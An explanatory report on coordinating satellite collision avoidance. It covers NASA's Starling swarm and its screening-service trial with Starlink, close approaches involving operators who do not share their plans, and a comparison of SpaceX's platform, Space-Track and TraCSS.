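Operators could avoid double burns if each knew the other's plan in time. The military's eight-hour screening cycle is too slow for that when both fleets react quickly. Suppose screenings run at 08:00 and 16:00, and the first alerts fleets A and B to a conjunction at 18:00. At 09:00 A's software schedules a burn for 12:00, and at 10:00 B's software schedules one for 13:00. Both operators submit their new ephemerides immediately, but the military does not compare them until 16:00, after both satellites have burned. Either fleet might manage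 another burn before 18:00, but again neither would know whether the other was doing the same.

Hejduk and colleagues conclude that under the existing arrangements this situation is "simply not resolvable". One remedy is to slow down and plan for the 16 hours that screening can take, as Newman and Hejduk (2024) advise operators in *Automating Maneuvers*. In an earlier abstract for the same paper, Hejduk and Newman note that the screening process is more than 30 years old and wasn't designed for automation. They add that many operators wrongly assume automated maneuvers must happen in real time, when a satellite's designers could plan for the wait.

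Waiting has drawbacks, though. Nathan Benz, who managed the Starling experiment, told NASA that his team occasionally makes an unnecessary maneuver because it has to commit before better data arrives. A satellite that has to wait days to change its orbit may also miss the event it was meant to observe.

### One side always moves

NASA and SpaceX had already chosen one outcome from the table. Under their Space Act Agreement, a type of contract NASA makes with outside partners, SpaceX always moves and NASA keeps to burns it has announced at least 24 hours ahead. If screening takes the full 16 hours, SpaceX still has eight hours to get the results to its satellites and respond.

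Under the agreement, SpaceX makes all the avoidance burns and NASA cannot change its plans at short notice. Many science missions can operate within that restriction, but Starling could not easily do so because NASA had built it to test satellites that plan and make their own maneuvers.

Naming one responsible party is also not enough when both fleets burn at short notice. A Starlink satellite might dodge while the other satellite makes a routine orbit correction, and the two burns could still cancel out. To be safe, the party that holds its course has to give up all quick corrections. That would be very hard for a fleet that has to stay in tight formation with small burns almost every day.

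Hejduk and colleagues doubt that making one party responsible for everything will scale to several large automated fleets. Two fleets may both promise to move. Starcloud, an American company planning data centers in orbit, tells the FCC in its license application that its satellites will take responsibility for moving when coordination is impossible and the risk exceeds its own threshold. SpaceX makes much the same promise for Starlink. If the two companies cannot reach each other, both promises apply and both satellites move. A separate agreement between them would solve this, but ten such fleets would need 45 agreements, one for each pair.

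### Four small satellites near Starlink

Starling's satellites are CubeSats, small satellites built in standard 10 cm units. NASA's *What is Starling* compares each one in size to two stacked cereal boxes. The satellites launched from New Zealand in July 2023, fly no more than about 270 km apart, and can message one another by radio. Their first task was to test navigation, networking and joint decisions in a swarm.

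Starling's proximity to Starlink was unplanned. NASA had booked a shared launch that would have put the swarm at about 550 km, among the Starlink satellites. The agency's conjunction specialists advised flying 10 km higher, according to SpaceNews, and the swarm ended up at about 575 km. It still had conjunctions with one of Starlink's shells, though most stayed below the usual thresholds. This was the first time that two highly automated fleets, both able to move at short notice, had operated close together.

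NASA, SpaceX and several partners began working on a solution in the summer of 2021 and planned to test it in an extended mission called Starling 1.5. The US Department of Commerce contributed some money and observed, because it was developing its own traffic coordination system. Emergent Space Technologies, which wrote Starling's maneuver software, extended it to store a snapshot of nearby objects, as Starlink's software does. The software could then calculate Pc and plan an avoidance maneuver on board, but it had to wait for a service on the ground to clear the new path before firing the thruster.

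### A screening service that answers within a minute

The ground service stores the latest ephemeris of every participating satellite. When an operator submits a new ephemeris, the service compares it with all the others and sends CDMs back within a minute. To save time, it first discards pairs of satellites whose orbits never come near each other, then compares the remaining paths directly. The service can also include debris if someone supplies predicted paths for it.

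The one-minute target exists because some satellites are only briefly in contact with the ground. In a single contact, the satellite has to send down its plan, and its control center has to turn the plan into an ephemeris, have it screened, and send back the result. If the screening takes too long, the satellite flies out of range before it gets the result.

An operator labels each ephemeris in one of three ways:

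- **Candidate:** the operator is exploring this path. Only that operator receives the results.
- **Candidate-definitive:** the operator will follow this path if the screening finds no serious conjunction. The operator can also submit a ranked list, and the service adopts the highest-ranked path that passes.
- **Definitive:** the operator intends to follow this path whatever the screening finds. The service adopts it and informs the operators of any satellites it comes too close to.

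For some time the designers expected everyone to use the candidate-definitive label. The service would accept only paths without serious conflicts, and whoever submitted a conflicting path later would have to change it, so nobody would need to negotiate. But a clear path can later become dangerous when a satellite without propulsion drifts toward it, or when solar activity increases drag. The service would then reject the next routine update, and the operator that sent it would have to move its satellite.

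That would penalize operators for sharing fresh data. Suppose one operator updates its ephemerides every hour and another once a day, and a conflict develops between them at a random moment. The hourly operator will be the next to submit about 98% of the time, so it will nearly always have to move. The daily operator could avoid most maneuvers by updating rarely.

The designers also considered a central authority that would assign each maneuver under a detailed set of rules. Operators would have had to disclose private details of how their fleets work, and the authority would have had to track every special arrangement between pairs of companies. Newman and Hejduk note that even one of the least disputed proposals, that a satellite passing through a constellation should give way, already has local variants. They also think it highly unlikely that Europe, Japan, India and others would accept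 one rulebook, let alone Russia and China. The authority would also have had no way to enforce an order that an operator ignored.

### Claiming responsibility

The system that NASA and SpaceX chose does not assign responsibility. When the service finds a conjunction that exceeds either operator's threshold, it adds an entry to a shared board. Each operator can then take a position:

| Entry | Meaning | What the other operator can do |
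|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody has taken a position yet | Wait, negotiate or claim the conjunction |
| Claimed | One operator will move and submit a new ephemeris shortly | Hold its course until the encounter is over |
| Refused | One operator will not or cannot move | Claim the conjunction and move |

When Starling claims responsibility for resolving a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, its software plans a burn and submits the resulting path. The service checks that the new path resolves the conjunction without creating another. The board then grays out the entry but keeps it visible until the satellites have passed each other. Starlink should avoid new maneuvers until then. If it makes one anyway, it may have to maneuver again to correct any problem the first one caused. If drag shifts either satellite's path and the risk rises again, the service reopens the entry.

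This fixes much of what went wrong with Aeolus in 2019, when ESA could not tell whether SpaceX had read its messages. Newman and Hejduk object to standing rules on the same grounds, because a rule can name the responsible operator while others don't know whether that operator has noticed the danger or lost contact with its satellite. On the board, an operator that has not responded stays at "None", and the other can take over while there is still time. A claim without a new ephemeris is also a visible warning. Even a cleared ephemeris only describes a planned burn and does not prove that the thruster fired.

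Refusing to move can be reasonable. The satellite may have no propulsion, its thruster may have failed, or the conjunction may have appeared too late to plan a burn. The operator may also consider the risk acceptable. At a collision probability of 10⁻⁵, an operator with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ has no reason to act, so a more cautious neighbor has to move or accept the risk. The operator with the stricter threshold therefore makes more of the maneuvers between the two fleets.

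An operator can also exploit the system by waiting. As in OneWeb's encounter with Starlink, the slower operator has to choose first, so a faster fleet that leaves its entry at "None" could avoid every maneuver between them. Hejduk and colleagues accept that no system can prevent this and want licensing agencies to issue guidance on sharing the burden fairly. The service would record every response, so regulators could check afterward how an operator behaved. That may deter abuse, but if both operators refuse to maneuver, the service cannot make either satellite move.

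### How aircraft do it

Airliners solve a similar problem with the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). When two aircraft come dangerously close, their TCAS units exchange data by radio and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, one reverses its instruction according to a fixed rule based on the aircraft's identification codes. Like the Starling protocol, TCAS relies on the two sides sharing their planned maneuvers.

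Smyrnakis (2016), in *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters*, warns that contradictory instructions greatly increase the risk of an accident, and cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. One crew descended because TCAS told them to, while the other descended on a ground controller's instructions. Satellite operators could make the same mistake if their software claims a conjunction while their staff agree to something different by phone. The board therefore has to show the latest decision, whether software or staff made it.

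Smyrnakis also tested a way for two small drones to coordinate without exchanging plans. The drones fly toward each other and have to choose different altitudes. Each predicts the other's choice from what it has observed and picks its own accordingly, using a variant of fictitious play. This requires each drone to see what the other does and have time to respond. Satellites can rarely do this, because a burn may go unnoticed for hours and a particular pair may meet only once.

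Satellites differ from aircraft in other ways too. Two aircraft on a collision course can change height within seconds, and usually both do. In orbit, one burn is normally enough, and a second uses more propellant and adds uncertainty. Afterward, an airliner can return to its assigned altitude with air traffic control supervising. A satellite's burn changes its position for days, so software has to check the new path against many other objects, and no traffic controller can order those objects out of the way. Regulators also require airliners to carry compatible equipment, while satellite operators can choose whether to join a screening service.

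### Practicing on harmless encounters

Few of Starling's encounters with Starlink were dangerous enough to require a maneuver, so the team planned to set the threshold far below the usual 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The software would then treat harmless passes as if they needed action. If this still produced too few events, controllers could lower the swarm into the Starlink shell.

People would monitor the automated process and could stop it with what Hejduk and colleagues call kill switches. NASA's conjunction specialists would separately watch every encounter in case the process failed. If Pc rose above the ordinary threshold, staff would remove the case from the experiment and handle it manually.

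Under these conditions a stop control is very safe to use, because if someone cancels a practice maneuver when Pc is one in ten million, the satellites will almost certainly miss each other anyway. In a dangerous encounter, stopping a burn could cause the collision that the burn was meant to prevent, especially if the other satellite is holding its course because of the claim. The safeguards were sensible for a first test, but they kept the software from handling the encounters in which its decisions would matter most.

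### What NASA and SpaceX flew

In August 2023, a few weeks after launch, Cannon expected the experiment to begin in January 2024 and last nine months (*Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission*, 2023). Then one of the four satellites began to need frequent software restarts. Newman and Hejduk report that this delayed the start by about five months.

Benz reports in *Starling CubeSat Swarm* that during the swarm's first mission, the software could plan corrections to a satellite's orbit on board, but timing inconsistencies prevented the satellites from carrying them out. Hunter (2025), in *NASA Small Spacecraft & Distributed Systems*, later listed both planning and execution as achievements for a single satellite.

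In March 2025, NASA announced that the coordination test had succeeded. Starling reversed the usual roles by accepting responsibility for moving through the screening service, then planned and made a maneuver on its own that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. SpaceNews' *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms* quotes Roger Hunter, the NASA program manager, calling it the first demonstration of collaborative traffic management "between two different types of spacecraft".

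The table compares the plans with what these accounts report:

| | Plan | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to September 2024, then May 20 to December 31, 2024 | Test announced in March 2025, operations complete by December 2025 |
| Ground service | NASA would adapt Freddie, its software for keeping drones apart | SpaceX built the service to a joint design |
| Screening time | Under one minute | No figure |
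| Serious conjunctions found on board | Nearly all | No figure |
| Conjunctions resolved by Starling | Nearly all that counted as serious | One described, no total |

The one encounter may not have been real. NASA's 2025 announcement calls it a close approach, but *What is Starling*, which the agency revised in March 2026, calls what appears to be the same event a "conjunction simulation test". Both descriptions could be right if the team treated a real but harmless pass as a dangerous one, as it had planned to. The later wording could also mean that the conjunction existed only in software. SpaceNews refers to "maneuvers", so there may have been more than one. Hejduk and Newman promised results from the experiment in their early abstract, but because of the delay, the finished paper mostly describes plans.

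NASA's account is good evidence that a satellite can accept responsibility through a shared service and then move without a person planning the burn. One cooperative encounter gives little indication of how often the process would fail. It also doesn't show what would happen in harder cases, such as when both operators refuse to move, a claimed burn fails, or a neighboring satellite changes course after the claim. Four small satellites put far less strain on the system than a second fleet of thousands would.

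Newman and Hejduk expected SpaceX to keep the service running and open it to other operators, which it has since begun to do. But *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) notes that operators still often decide by email who is responsible for moving.

### Neighbors that don't share their plans

The protocol helps only with satellites whose operators submit their paths. Starling has since tested tools that could detect some of the others. Its star trackers, cameras that normally help a satellite work out which way it is pointing, also turned out to detect passing objects. By December 2025 they had identified more than 2,500, some as far as 3,000 km away, according to Hunter's slides. He told SpaceNews that the resulting positions were more accurate than those in existing catalogs.

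NASA (2025) describes combining these observations with autoNGC, separate onboard navigation and maneuver software, so that a swarm could detect nearby objects and plan its own way around them. *Flight Test of the autonomous Navigation, Guidance, and Control (autoNGC) Software* (2026) reports that the software predicted a Starling satellite's path and uncertainty three days ahead and computed corrections to its orbit. NASA has extended the mission until at least 2028 (Space.com, *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*). Better cameras could detect a neighbor's change of course sooner, but they cannot detect a burn that its operator has planned for an hour from now.

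## Close approaches when plans are not shared, 2025 and 2026

Starling and Starlink could agree on which satellite would move because both submitted their paths to the same service. Many operators submit nothing or send files that are late or wrong. In 2025 and 2026, SpaceX publicly blamed several close approaches on such operators, and some of the companies involved disagreed.

### A 200 m pass, two days after launch

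At 04:03 UTC on December 10, 2025, a Kinetica-1 rocket built by the Chinese company CAS Space took off from Jiuquan with nine satellites from China, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal. Jonathan's Space Report (2026), McDowell's newsletter, reports that one of the satellites came dangerously close to STARLINK-6079 at about 03:30 UTC on December 12. SpaceX put the distance at 200 m.

Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, wrote on X that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated with the operators of satellites already in orbit. In the post, which TechSpot quotes, he blamed most of the risk in space on "the lack of coordination between satellite operators". CAS Space replied that it chooses every launch window to avoid known satellites and debris, which it called "a mandatory procedure", according to *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX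 says*. China in Space's *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation* adds that CAS Space offered to help as the launch provider. CAS Space later denied responsibility, arguing that the satellite's own operator was already in charge when the pass happened, according to heise online's *Dangerously Close*.

That operator may not have beenChinese. McDowell thinks the satellite may have been UAE-813, which belongs to the space agency of the United Arab Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Starlink VP confirms ‘dangerously close’ Chinese launch incident* (2025) calls it a Chinese satellite and names the wrong rocket, a Long March 2D.

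### The launch screening gap

Before a launch, the launch company compares the planned path with the catalog and rules out departure times that would lead to a close pass. This check is useful only for a short time, because no rocket delivers its satellites exactly where it should. A satellite at 550 km covers 94.6 radians a day, so if the rocket releases it just 1 km too high, after two days it lags behind its predicted position by

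3/2 × 94.6 × 1 km × 2 ≈ 284 km

A check made before liftoff is therefore almost useless for a pass two days later. McDowell agrees with CAS Space that this pass, more than 47 hours after launch, fell outside the usual screening window.

The next protection is the military catalog, but adding new satellites to it takes time. Radars first have to find the satellites, which fly close together, and tell them apart. In its July 2026 filing, SpaceX says that one day to several weeks pass between the end of launch screening and the first routine screening. For the Kinetica-1 launch, the US published orbits for all nine satellites by December 12. McDowell calls that notably faster than for other recent launches of this kind, but the tracking data still came too late for SpaceX to make an avoidance burn.

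During the gap, the satellite's owner is usually the best source of its position. If the satellite carries a satellite navigation receiver, the owner can download its position and submit an ephemeris under a temporary catalog number arranged before launch. Many owners do not download the position or submit an ephemeris. SpaceX does, although the download takes several hours and the file may then wait up to eight more hours for a screening.

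CAS Space was describing its check of the launch itself, and Nicolls was complaining that nobody had told Starlink where the satellites were two days later, so both can be right. His post overstated the problem, though, if "no coordination" was meant to include the launch check. The launch company considered its job finished, and the new owner may still have been trying to contact its satellite.

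SpaceX's remedy is to release satellites at a low altitude. Its own satellites start at about 300 km, beneath most traffic, and climb only after screening. Kinetica-1 released its satellites at 543 to 562 km, among working Starlink satellites. But its payload included a 10 cm student CubeSat from Nepal, and satellites that small rarely have thrusters to climb with. At 300 km, drag would bring one down within weeks. Lowering the Starlink fleet may help more. According to SpaceX's *Starlink Constellation Altitudes*, the whole fleet should be working below 500 km by the end of 2026, so a launch to 550 km would no longer put satellites directly into its main shells.

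The July filing attributes three failed avoidances to the Kinetica-1 launch, so the 200 m pass was probably not the only risky one. The same gap caused two more failed avoidances after launches on an American rocket, Rocket Lab's Electron.

### From 9,000 m to 60 m

Another encounter in late 2025, described in SpaceX's *Stargaze*, involved a Starlink satellite and an already tracked satellite whose operator did not share ephemerides. They were predicted to miss by about 9,000 m, but five hours before closest approach the non-Starlink satellite maneuvered and cut the predicted miss to about 60 m. The Stargaze tracking system detected the change using star trackers on Starlink satellites and sent out new CDMs. Within an hour of the detection, the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance maneuver.

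The burn that caused the trouble was probably tiny. A push of 0.2 m/s along the direction of flight is enough to move a satellite

3 × 0.2 m/s × 18,000 s ≈ 11 km

in five hours. A predicted miss of 9 km is little protection against a neighbor that may fire its thrusters without notice.

SpaceX argues that the avoidance might have failed if observations had been less frequent, if screening had taken longer, or if the response had needed human approval. These delays differ greatly in length. To compare them, assume that the Starlink satellite makes the same 990-second burn as STARLINK-37547 did in May 2026. That changes its speed by 0.3 m/s and moves it about 1 km up or down half a lap later, so the burn has to begin about an hour before the encounter. Planning took up to another hour. This leaves roughly three of the five hours for everything else:

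| Step | Likely delay | Does it fit into three hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Stargaze detects the burn | SpaceX says only "quickly" | Yes |
| Radars that see the object a few times a day detect it | Up to several hours | Often not |
| SpaceX's platform screens the new path | Typically under a minute | Yes |
| The military screens it, once every eight hours | 0 to 8 hours | In about three cases out of eight |
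| A person on duty approves the burn | Perhaps 10 minutes | Yes |
| A person on call approves the burn | Minutes to hours | Usually, unless the page fails |

The platform's screening time comes from SpaceX's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*. The three-in-eight figure favors the military system by assuming that trackers detect the burn at once and that the results arrive immediately.

Frequent tracking and fast screening therefore made the avoidance possible. A ten-minute review by someone already at a desk would have used about a twentieth of the spare time, and Starlink already staffs an operations phone around the clock. The review would have fitted even if Stargaze had needed two hours to establish the new orbit. SpaceX's warning applies much more strongly to a system that relies on waking somebody up. In 2019, for example, a faulty pager kept SpaceX's operator from seeing ESA's messages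 for days.

SpaceX did not name the satellites or the other operator, or give exact times, so outsiders cannot check its account. The company also published the account to introduce Stargaze, so it had a reason to stress how little time there was.

People can also supervise without delaying the burn if the software schedules it and an operator can still cancel it. The operator could use the time before the burn to phone the other company. SpaceX said the other satellite "was performing maneuvers", and the avoidance software could not determine whether another burn would follow. A second burn could have undone the Starlink maneuver. However, the operator may not have a number to call, as SpaceX reports that operators often fail to share consistent contact details.

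### What counts as announcing a maneuver

SpaceX and Astroscale, a Japanese company that inspects and removes debris, disagree over whether Astroscale announced one of its maneuvers. They can disagree in good faith because "announced" has no agreed meaning.

If an operator uploads its plan just after one military screening and burns before the next, the file is on Space-Track for hours, but no CDM based on it reaches anyone in time. The operator can then show that it gave notice even though its neighbor received no warning. The same problem arises if the operator sends the file to a different platform, gives the date of a burn without the resulting path, or changes the burn after announcing it.

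SpaceX complains to the FCC that some operators upload files only before planned maneuvers, or only after radar data have shown a high-risk conjunction, and that others upload too late for screening or do not permit the use of CDMs. Such disputes are easy to settle if a shared service records when each file arrived, which burns it contained and when other operators received the result. The companies would also need to agree on a minimum notice period. NASA gives SpaceX at least 24 hours' notice under their agreement, but that agreement binds only the two of them.

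### 164,000 close approaches

In October 2026 SpaceX published figures on how common unannounced maneuvers are. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that over six months, Starlink satellites had about 164,000 close approaches, roughly 900 a day, within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. SpaceX also said that Starlink had encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites during 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths.

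WFTV does not say how near a pass must be to count among the 900 daily "close" approaches. Fleets usually screen with volumes tens of kilometers long, so most of these passes may have been harmless. It also doesn't follow that these approaches caused the 207,152 avoidance maneuvers Starlink made in half a year. But if even a tenth of them called for a quick decision with human approval, reviewers would face an urgent case every 16 minutes. Operators could handle one late encounter with a phone call, but 90 a day would need a dedicated team.

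Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) counted 3,844 active satellites outside Starlink that could maneuver, in all orbits, on November 26. The 650 would be about one in six of them. The figure of half is a share of operators, not satellites, so a company with a hundred satellites counts the same as a university with one.

At the International Astronautical Congress that month, Nicolls showed a chart of organizations that do not share their plans. *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Chinese and Russian organizations stood out, but that some in the United States, Europe and Japan did not share either. China's part looks smaller when measured by maneuvers. *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink* (Bela) found seven Chinese satellites among the 20 objects that Starlink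 avoided most in the second half of 2025. Together they caused 3,732 maneuvers, or 2.5% of the total.

SpaceX's July filing allows a check on Nicolls's claim that poor coordination causes most of the risk. It lists 22 cases in six months in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended:

| Cause | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking | 1 | 11 | 12 |
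| Newly launched satellites in the screening gap | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Space-Track outage that delayed a CDM | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Missing or inaccurate ephemeris from a satellite that maneuvers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

More sharing would have helped in at most seven of these cases. Poor tracking caused twelve, nearly all involving objects that generally were not maneuvering. Five of the twelve involved RBSP A, a retired NASA probe with long booms and an elongated orbit. By this count, poor tracking is a bigger problem than unshared plans, but the list does not weight the cases by their probability of collision. It may also miss dangers that the software never detected, which unannounced maneuvers tend to create.

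### Why operators withhold or misstate their paths

Operators rarely explain why they keep their trajectories private. Sayers suspects political rivalry and distrust over data. Military operators have another reason, since a planned burn can reveal what a reconnaissance satellite is about to observe. A company may also fear that a competitor will use its data against it, as happened to OneWeb.

Starlink's guidance tells operators that an ephemeris "should not be treated as proprietary information" because safe flight depends on it. Operators have less incentive to share than that advice implies, because Starlink moves by default and an operator that shares nothing seldom has to make an avoidance maneuver itself. That operator runs a greater risk of losing its satellite, since Starlink cannot steer around a burn it doesn't know about. But the risk is small in any one week, and publishing reliable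 files every hour takes staff and software that a small team may not have.

Operators who do share their plans can accidentally mislead others through simple mistakes in their files. These files are normally the best source of orbit data. When Jankovic (2026) measured the errors in public orbit data for 501 Starlink satellites, he used SpaceX's own later ephemerides as a stand-in for the satellites' true positions. Space Data Association's *How the Space Safety Portal's use of synthetic covariance drives accuracy* warns about badly converted time systems and reference frames, and about inconsistent names. GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of UTC, so confusing the two misplaces a satellite in low Earth orbit by about 137 km.

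Announcing a burn that then fails can be worse than announcing nothing. If a satellite publishes a planned velocity change of 0.3 m/s and the thruster does not fire, the satellite will be 39 km from its announced position after 12 hours. In its guidance, Starlink therefore tells operators to compare predicted thrust with actual thrust, and to stop routine burns while they investigate a faulty thruster.

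Overconfident covariances often result from sources of error that the software leaves out. For example, orbit software that treats air density as exact will report too little uncertainty. Schiemenz added the uncertainties in air density and the Earth's gravity field to orbit calculations, and the stated uncertainties became more reliable in tests on the unrestricted objects in the US catalogs.

### Deciding with stale or overconfident data

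An automated system can easily reject absurd data. SpaceX's platform requires each file to contain at least six future positions, none below the Earth's surface, and speeds of no more than 70 km per second. These are minimum conditions for the calculation to run. An object moving faster than about 11 km per second would escape the Earth's gravity, so a file can pass these checks and still describe an impossible orbit. A file with the 18-second clock error would also pass.

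Finding a plausible but overconfident file takes a record of past errors. Starlink's guidance recommends the Mahalanobis distance, D, which compares the actual error in a prediction with the stated uncertainty:

D² = eᵀ C⁻¹ e

Here e is the three-dimensional difference between the predicted position and the position measured later, and C is the covariance of that difference. If C is realistic, D² averages 3 over many predictions. Suppose an operator's files give a standard deviation of 50 m in each direction, but the real figure is 150 m. Then D² averages 27, and multiplying by nine corrects the covariance.

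The correction can decide whether a satellite moves. With a predicted miss of 500 m and a combined radius of 10 m, the approximation used earlier gives:

- with σ = 50 m, Pc is below 10⁻²², and the satellite holds its course
- with σ = 150 m, Pc ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶, about 30 times Starlink's threshold, and it moves

Overconfidence can also exaggerate the danger of a very close predicted pass, as SpaceX argued in the OneWeb case. The correction works only if a satellite keeps behaving as it has in the past. A new satellite has no record, and an existing record becomes misleading if the satellite's thruster starts to fail. The Space Data Association instead pairs operators' paths with a "synthetic" covariance, which gives screening software a consistent basis.

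Stale data are harder to correct. If an operator shares nothing, its satellite may have moved since it was last tracked. The software can ignore that possibility and trust the old path, or it can widen the uncertainty to allow for a burn. The second choice better reflects what is known, but it can dilute Pc so much that a system relying on Pc alone would do nothing. For a combined radius of 10 m, Pc cannot reach Starlink's threshold once σ passes about 13 km, and an unseen burn of 0.3 m/s shifts a satellite by that much in four hours.

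SpaceX's additional criteria based on miss distance may cover some of these cases. The software can also request more observations, or move early and keep its published path up to date so that the other operator has at least one reliable trajectory. When tracking data and a submitted file conflict, however, the software cannot always determine which is correct. The file may be wrong, or it may correctly include a burn that has not happened yet. A human reviewer would see the same conflict and would have to ask the operator.

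Even an operator that shares its plans may not be able to predict its satellite's path accurately enough for others to avoid it. One of the 22 failed avoidances involved HydroGNSS-2, a European science satellite that was maneuvering at the time. Its operator had shared an ephemeris, but SpaceX found it too inaccurate to use in planning an avoidance maneuver.

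## Who runs the shared picture: SpaceX's platform and the US government's

Operators that want to share their plans need someone to collect them and compare them with everybody else's. The US military has done most of this work since 2009 and sends out the results through its Space-Track website. SpaceX now does it too, through a free platform with its own tracking system, Stargaze. So does the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which the US Department of Commerce is building to take over the military's work for civilian operators. All three services can warn about the same encounter, but they will not always give the same probability of collision.

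### How Stargaze turns sightings into orbits

Each Starlink satellite carries about three star trackers. As on Starling, other satellites and debris cross the cameras' pictures of the stars. SpaceX counts about 30 million such crossings a day from nearly 30,000 cameras, or one per camera every minute and a half. It describes the processing only in outline, but the geometry leaves few options:

1. Software picks out a spot that moves against the stars. The stars around it show in which direction the object lies.
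2. The Starlink satellite knows its own position, so the sighting gives a line in space that runs from the camera through the object. It does not give the distance.
3. The software combines sightings. An orbit has six unknowns, three for position and three for velocity, and each sighting supplies two angles, so it needs at least three. With more, it looks for the orbit that fits them best, and the leftover scatter helps to set the covariance.
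4. It extends the orbit into the future and passes the path to the screening platform.

Frequent sightings matter most when an object maneuvers. Suppose the cameras measure directions to within 10 arcseconds, or 1/360 of a degree. From 500 km away, a sighting locates the object to within about 24 m across the line of sight. A maneuver that changes a satellite's velocity by 0.2 m/s puts it a little over 100 m from its predicted position after ten minutes, so sightings soon stop fitting the old orbit.

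Stargaze, however, can only track objects of about half a meter or larger, while the military can track objects as small as about 10 cm, according to 林 (2026), *美軍准 SpaceX 獲敏感衛星數據 引發太空交通壟斷疑慮*, a Taiwanese summary of a report in The Guardian. Many fragments between those sizes can destroy a satellite. In Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026), a government expert says Stargaze covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit, because "their star trackers aren't telescopes."

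The 30 million sightings also say little about accuracy, and many may be of one Starlink satellite passing another. A month after the January 2026 announcement, SpaceNews' *Stargazing into the future of SSA* still found it unclear whether the data were any good. (SSA, or space situational awareness, is the trade's name for tracking objects in orbit.)

### What SpaceX's platform shows its users

SpaceX tested the platform with more than a dozen operators and had opened it to others by August 2026, according to SmallSat News (2026). As SpaceX's *Quick-Start Guide* explains, a new operator signs the terms of service and practices in a separate copy of the system before its files count. It then submits ephemerides of two kinds:

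- **Definitive:** the path the operator intends to fly, including planned burns. Every user can see it and the warnings it produces.
- **Hypothetical:** a trial path. The platform screens it once, and only the operator that submitted it sees the path and the results.

Starlink's documentation has no equivalent of the Starling experiment's candidate-definitive label, so an operator has to submit a trial path, read the results, and submit it again as definitive. The software also treats the newest definitive file as the best estimate of where a satellite will be, so a careless upload replaces a good path with a bad one for every user.

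SpaceX applies a stricter rule to the orbits that Stargaze itself calculates. If Stargaze predicts that an object will pass close to an operator's satellite, the operator receives the CDM but cannot view the trajectory it is based on. SpaceX may have good reasons for this, since its cameras presumably also detect military satellites.

An operator can still use the states and covariances in a CDM to recompute Pc, substitute its own estimate of where its satellite will be, and plan a burn to avoid the other object in the CDM. It can also track how the prediction changes across CDMs. But it cannot compare Stargaze's path with another tracker's over several days, or screen a new path for its satellite against all of Stargaze's objects without going back to SpaceX.

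The restriction also prevents operators from running the easiest test of a tracking service, which is to compare its predictions for their own satellites with the positions they know to within meters from satellite navigation. SpaceX could allow this test by showing each operator Stargaze's orbits for that operator's satellites, which would reveal nothing about anyone else's.

### Space-Track and its civilian successor

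Space-Track is primarily a military database and secondarily a public service. The Air Force Safety Center's *Commercial Integration* describes how companies enter maneuver and disposal plans into it, and names SpaceX as an example of good practice. The military's sensors detect small debris that SpaceX's Stargaze misses, but Payload, a space news outlet, reports that military trackers often are not told about a satellite's maneuvers or have trouble modeling them. In a 2022 trial with satellites in high orbits, COMSPOC found that adding operators' own data made position estimates seven times more accurate.

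A 2018 presidential directive assigned the civilian part of this work to the Commerce Department, partly to free the military to watch for threats. The department's Office of Space Commerce delivered the first TraCSS warnings to test users through Space-Track in September 2024. According to the office's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), TraCSS now screens the whole catalog every four hours, checks trial maneuvers on request, and keeps a directory of operators' contact details. Launch and reentry services are still to come, so TraCSS does not yet close the gap after launch that preceded the 200 m pass in December 2025.

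| | SpaceX's platform | Space-Track | TraCSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | A satellite operator | The US military | The US Commerce Department |
| Routine screening | Whenever a new path arrives | Every 8 hours | Every 4 hours |
| Time to check a planned path | Typically under 1 minute | Up to 16 hours | 2 to 5 minutes when introduced |
| Tracking data | Stargaze | Military sensors | Mainly the military catalog |
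| Orbits that outsiders may inspect | Starlink's and, for users, those other operators submit | Coarse orbits for most objects | Operators' paths, and precise orbits without covariance (planned) |
| Fee | None | None | None so far |

The two-to-five-minute figure comes from the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2*. Fast screening on request would not have helped much in the 60 m encounter of late 2025, because the operator that moved had submitted nothing. Routine screening every four hours would have helped, because the Starlink satellite had about three hours to spare. The chance of a screening in that time would have been three in four, compared with three in eight on an eight-hour cycle. But the military's radars would first have had to detect the burn.

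TraCSS and SpaceX's platform also treat outsiders differently. SpaceX lets only satellite operators use its platform's programming interface. TraCSS publishes the ephemerides it receives, and plans to publish its high-risk warnings too, so that researchers and rival services can use them without an account, but it keeps trial maneuvers private. SpaceX withholds the whole orbit that Stargaze computed, while TraCSS will publish precise orbits without the covariance needed to calculate a Pc.

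TraCSS, however, shares software and data with the military, so it does not independently check the military's results. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026), it uses the same software suite as Mission Delta 2, the Space Force unit that screens for Space-Track, and delivers "operationally equivalent" results. It also starts from the military's catalog. If both services give a Pc of 10⁻⁵, an operator learns little more than from one of them alone. An independent estimate has to come from other sensors, such as Stargaze or LeoLabs' radars. LeoLabs (2025) announced that the Commerce Department and the Space Force jointly licensed its catalog in September 2025.

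### A pilot that the White House tried to end

TraCSS has gained users while its funding has been in doubt. It had 17 pilot users in February 2026 and 35 in April. Oktenli reports 70 in August, covering more than 11,345 satellites. The number of users doubled from April to August, but the number of satellites rose by only 6% because the largest fleets, including Starlink, had joined early. By December the Office of Space Commerce counted 94 organizations with over 15,635 satellites, along with 14 national governments with read-only accounts.

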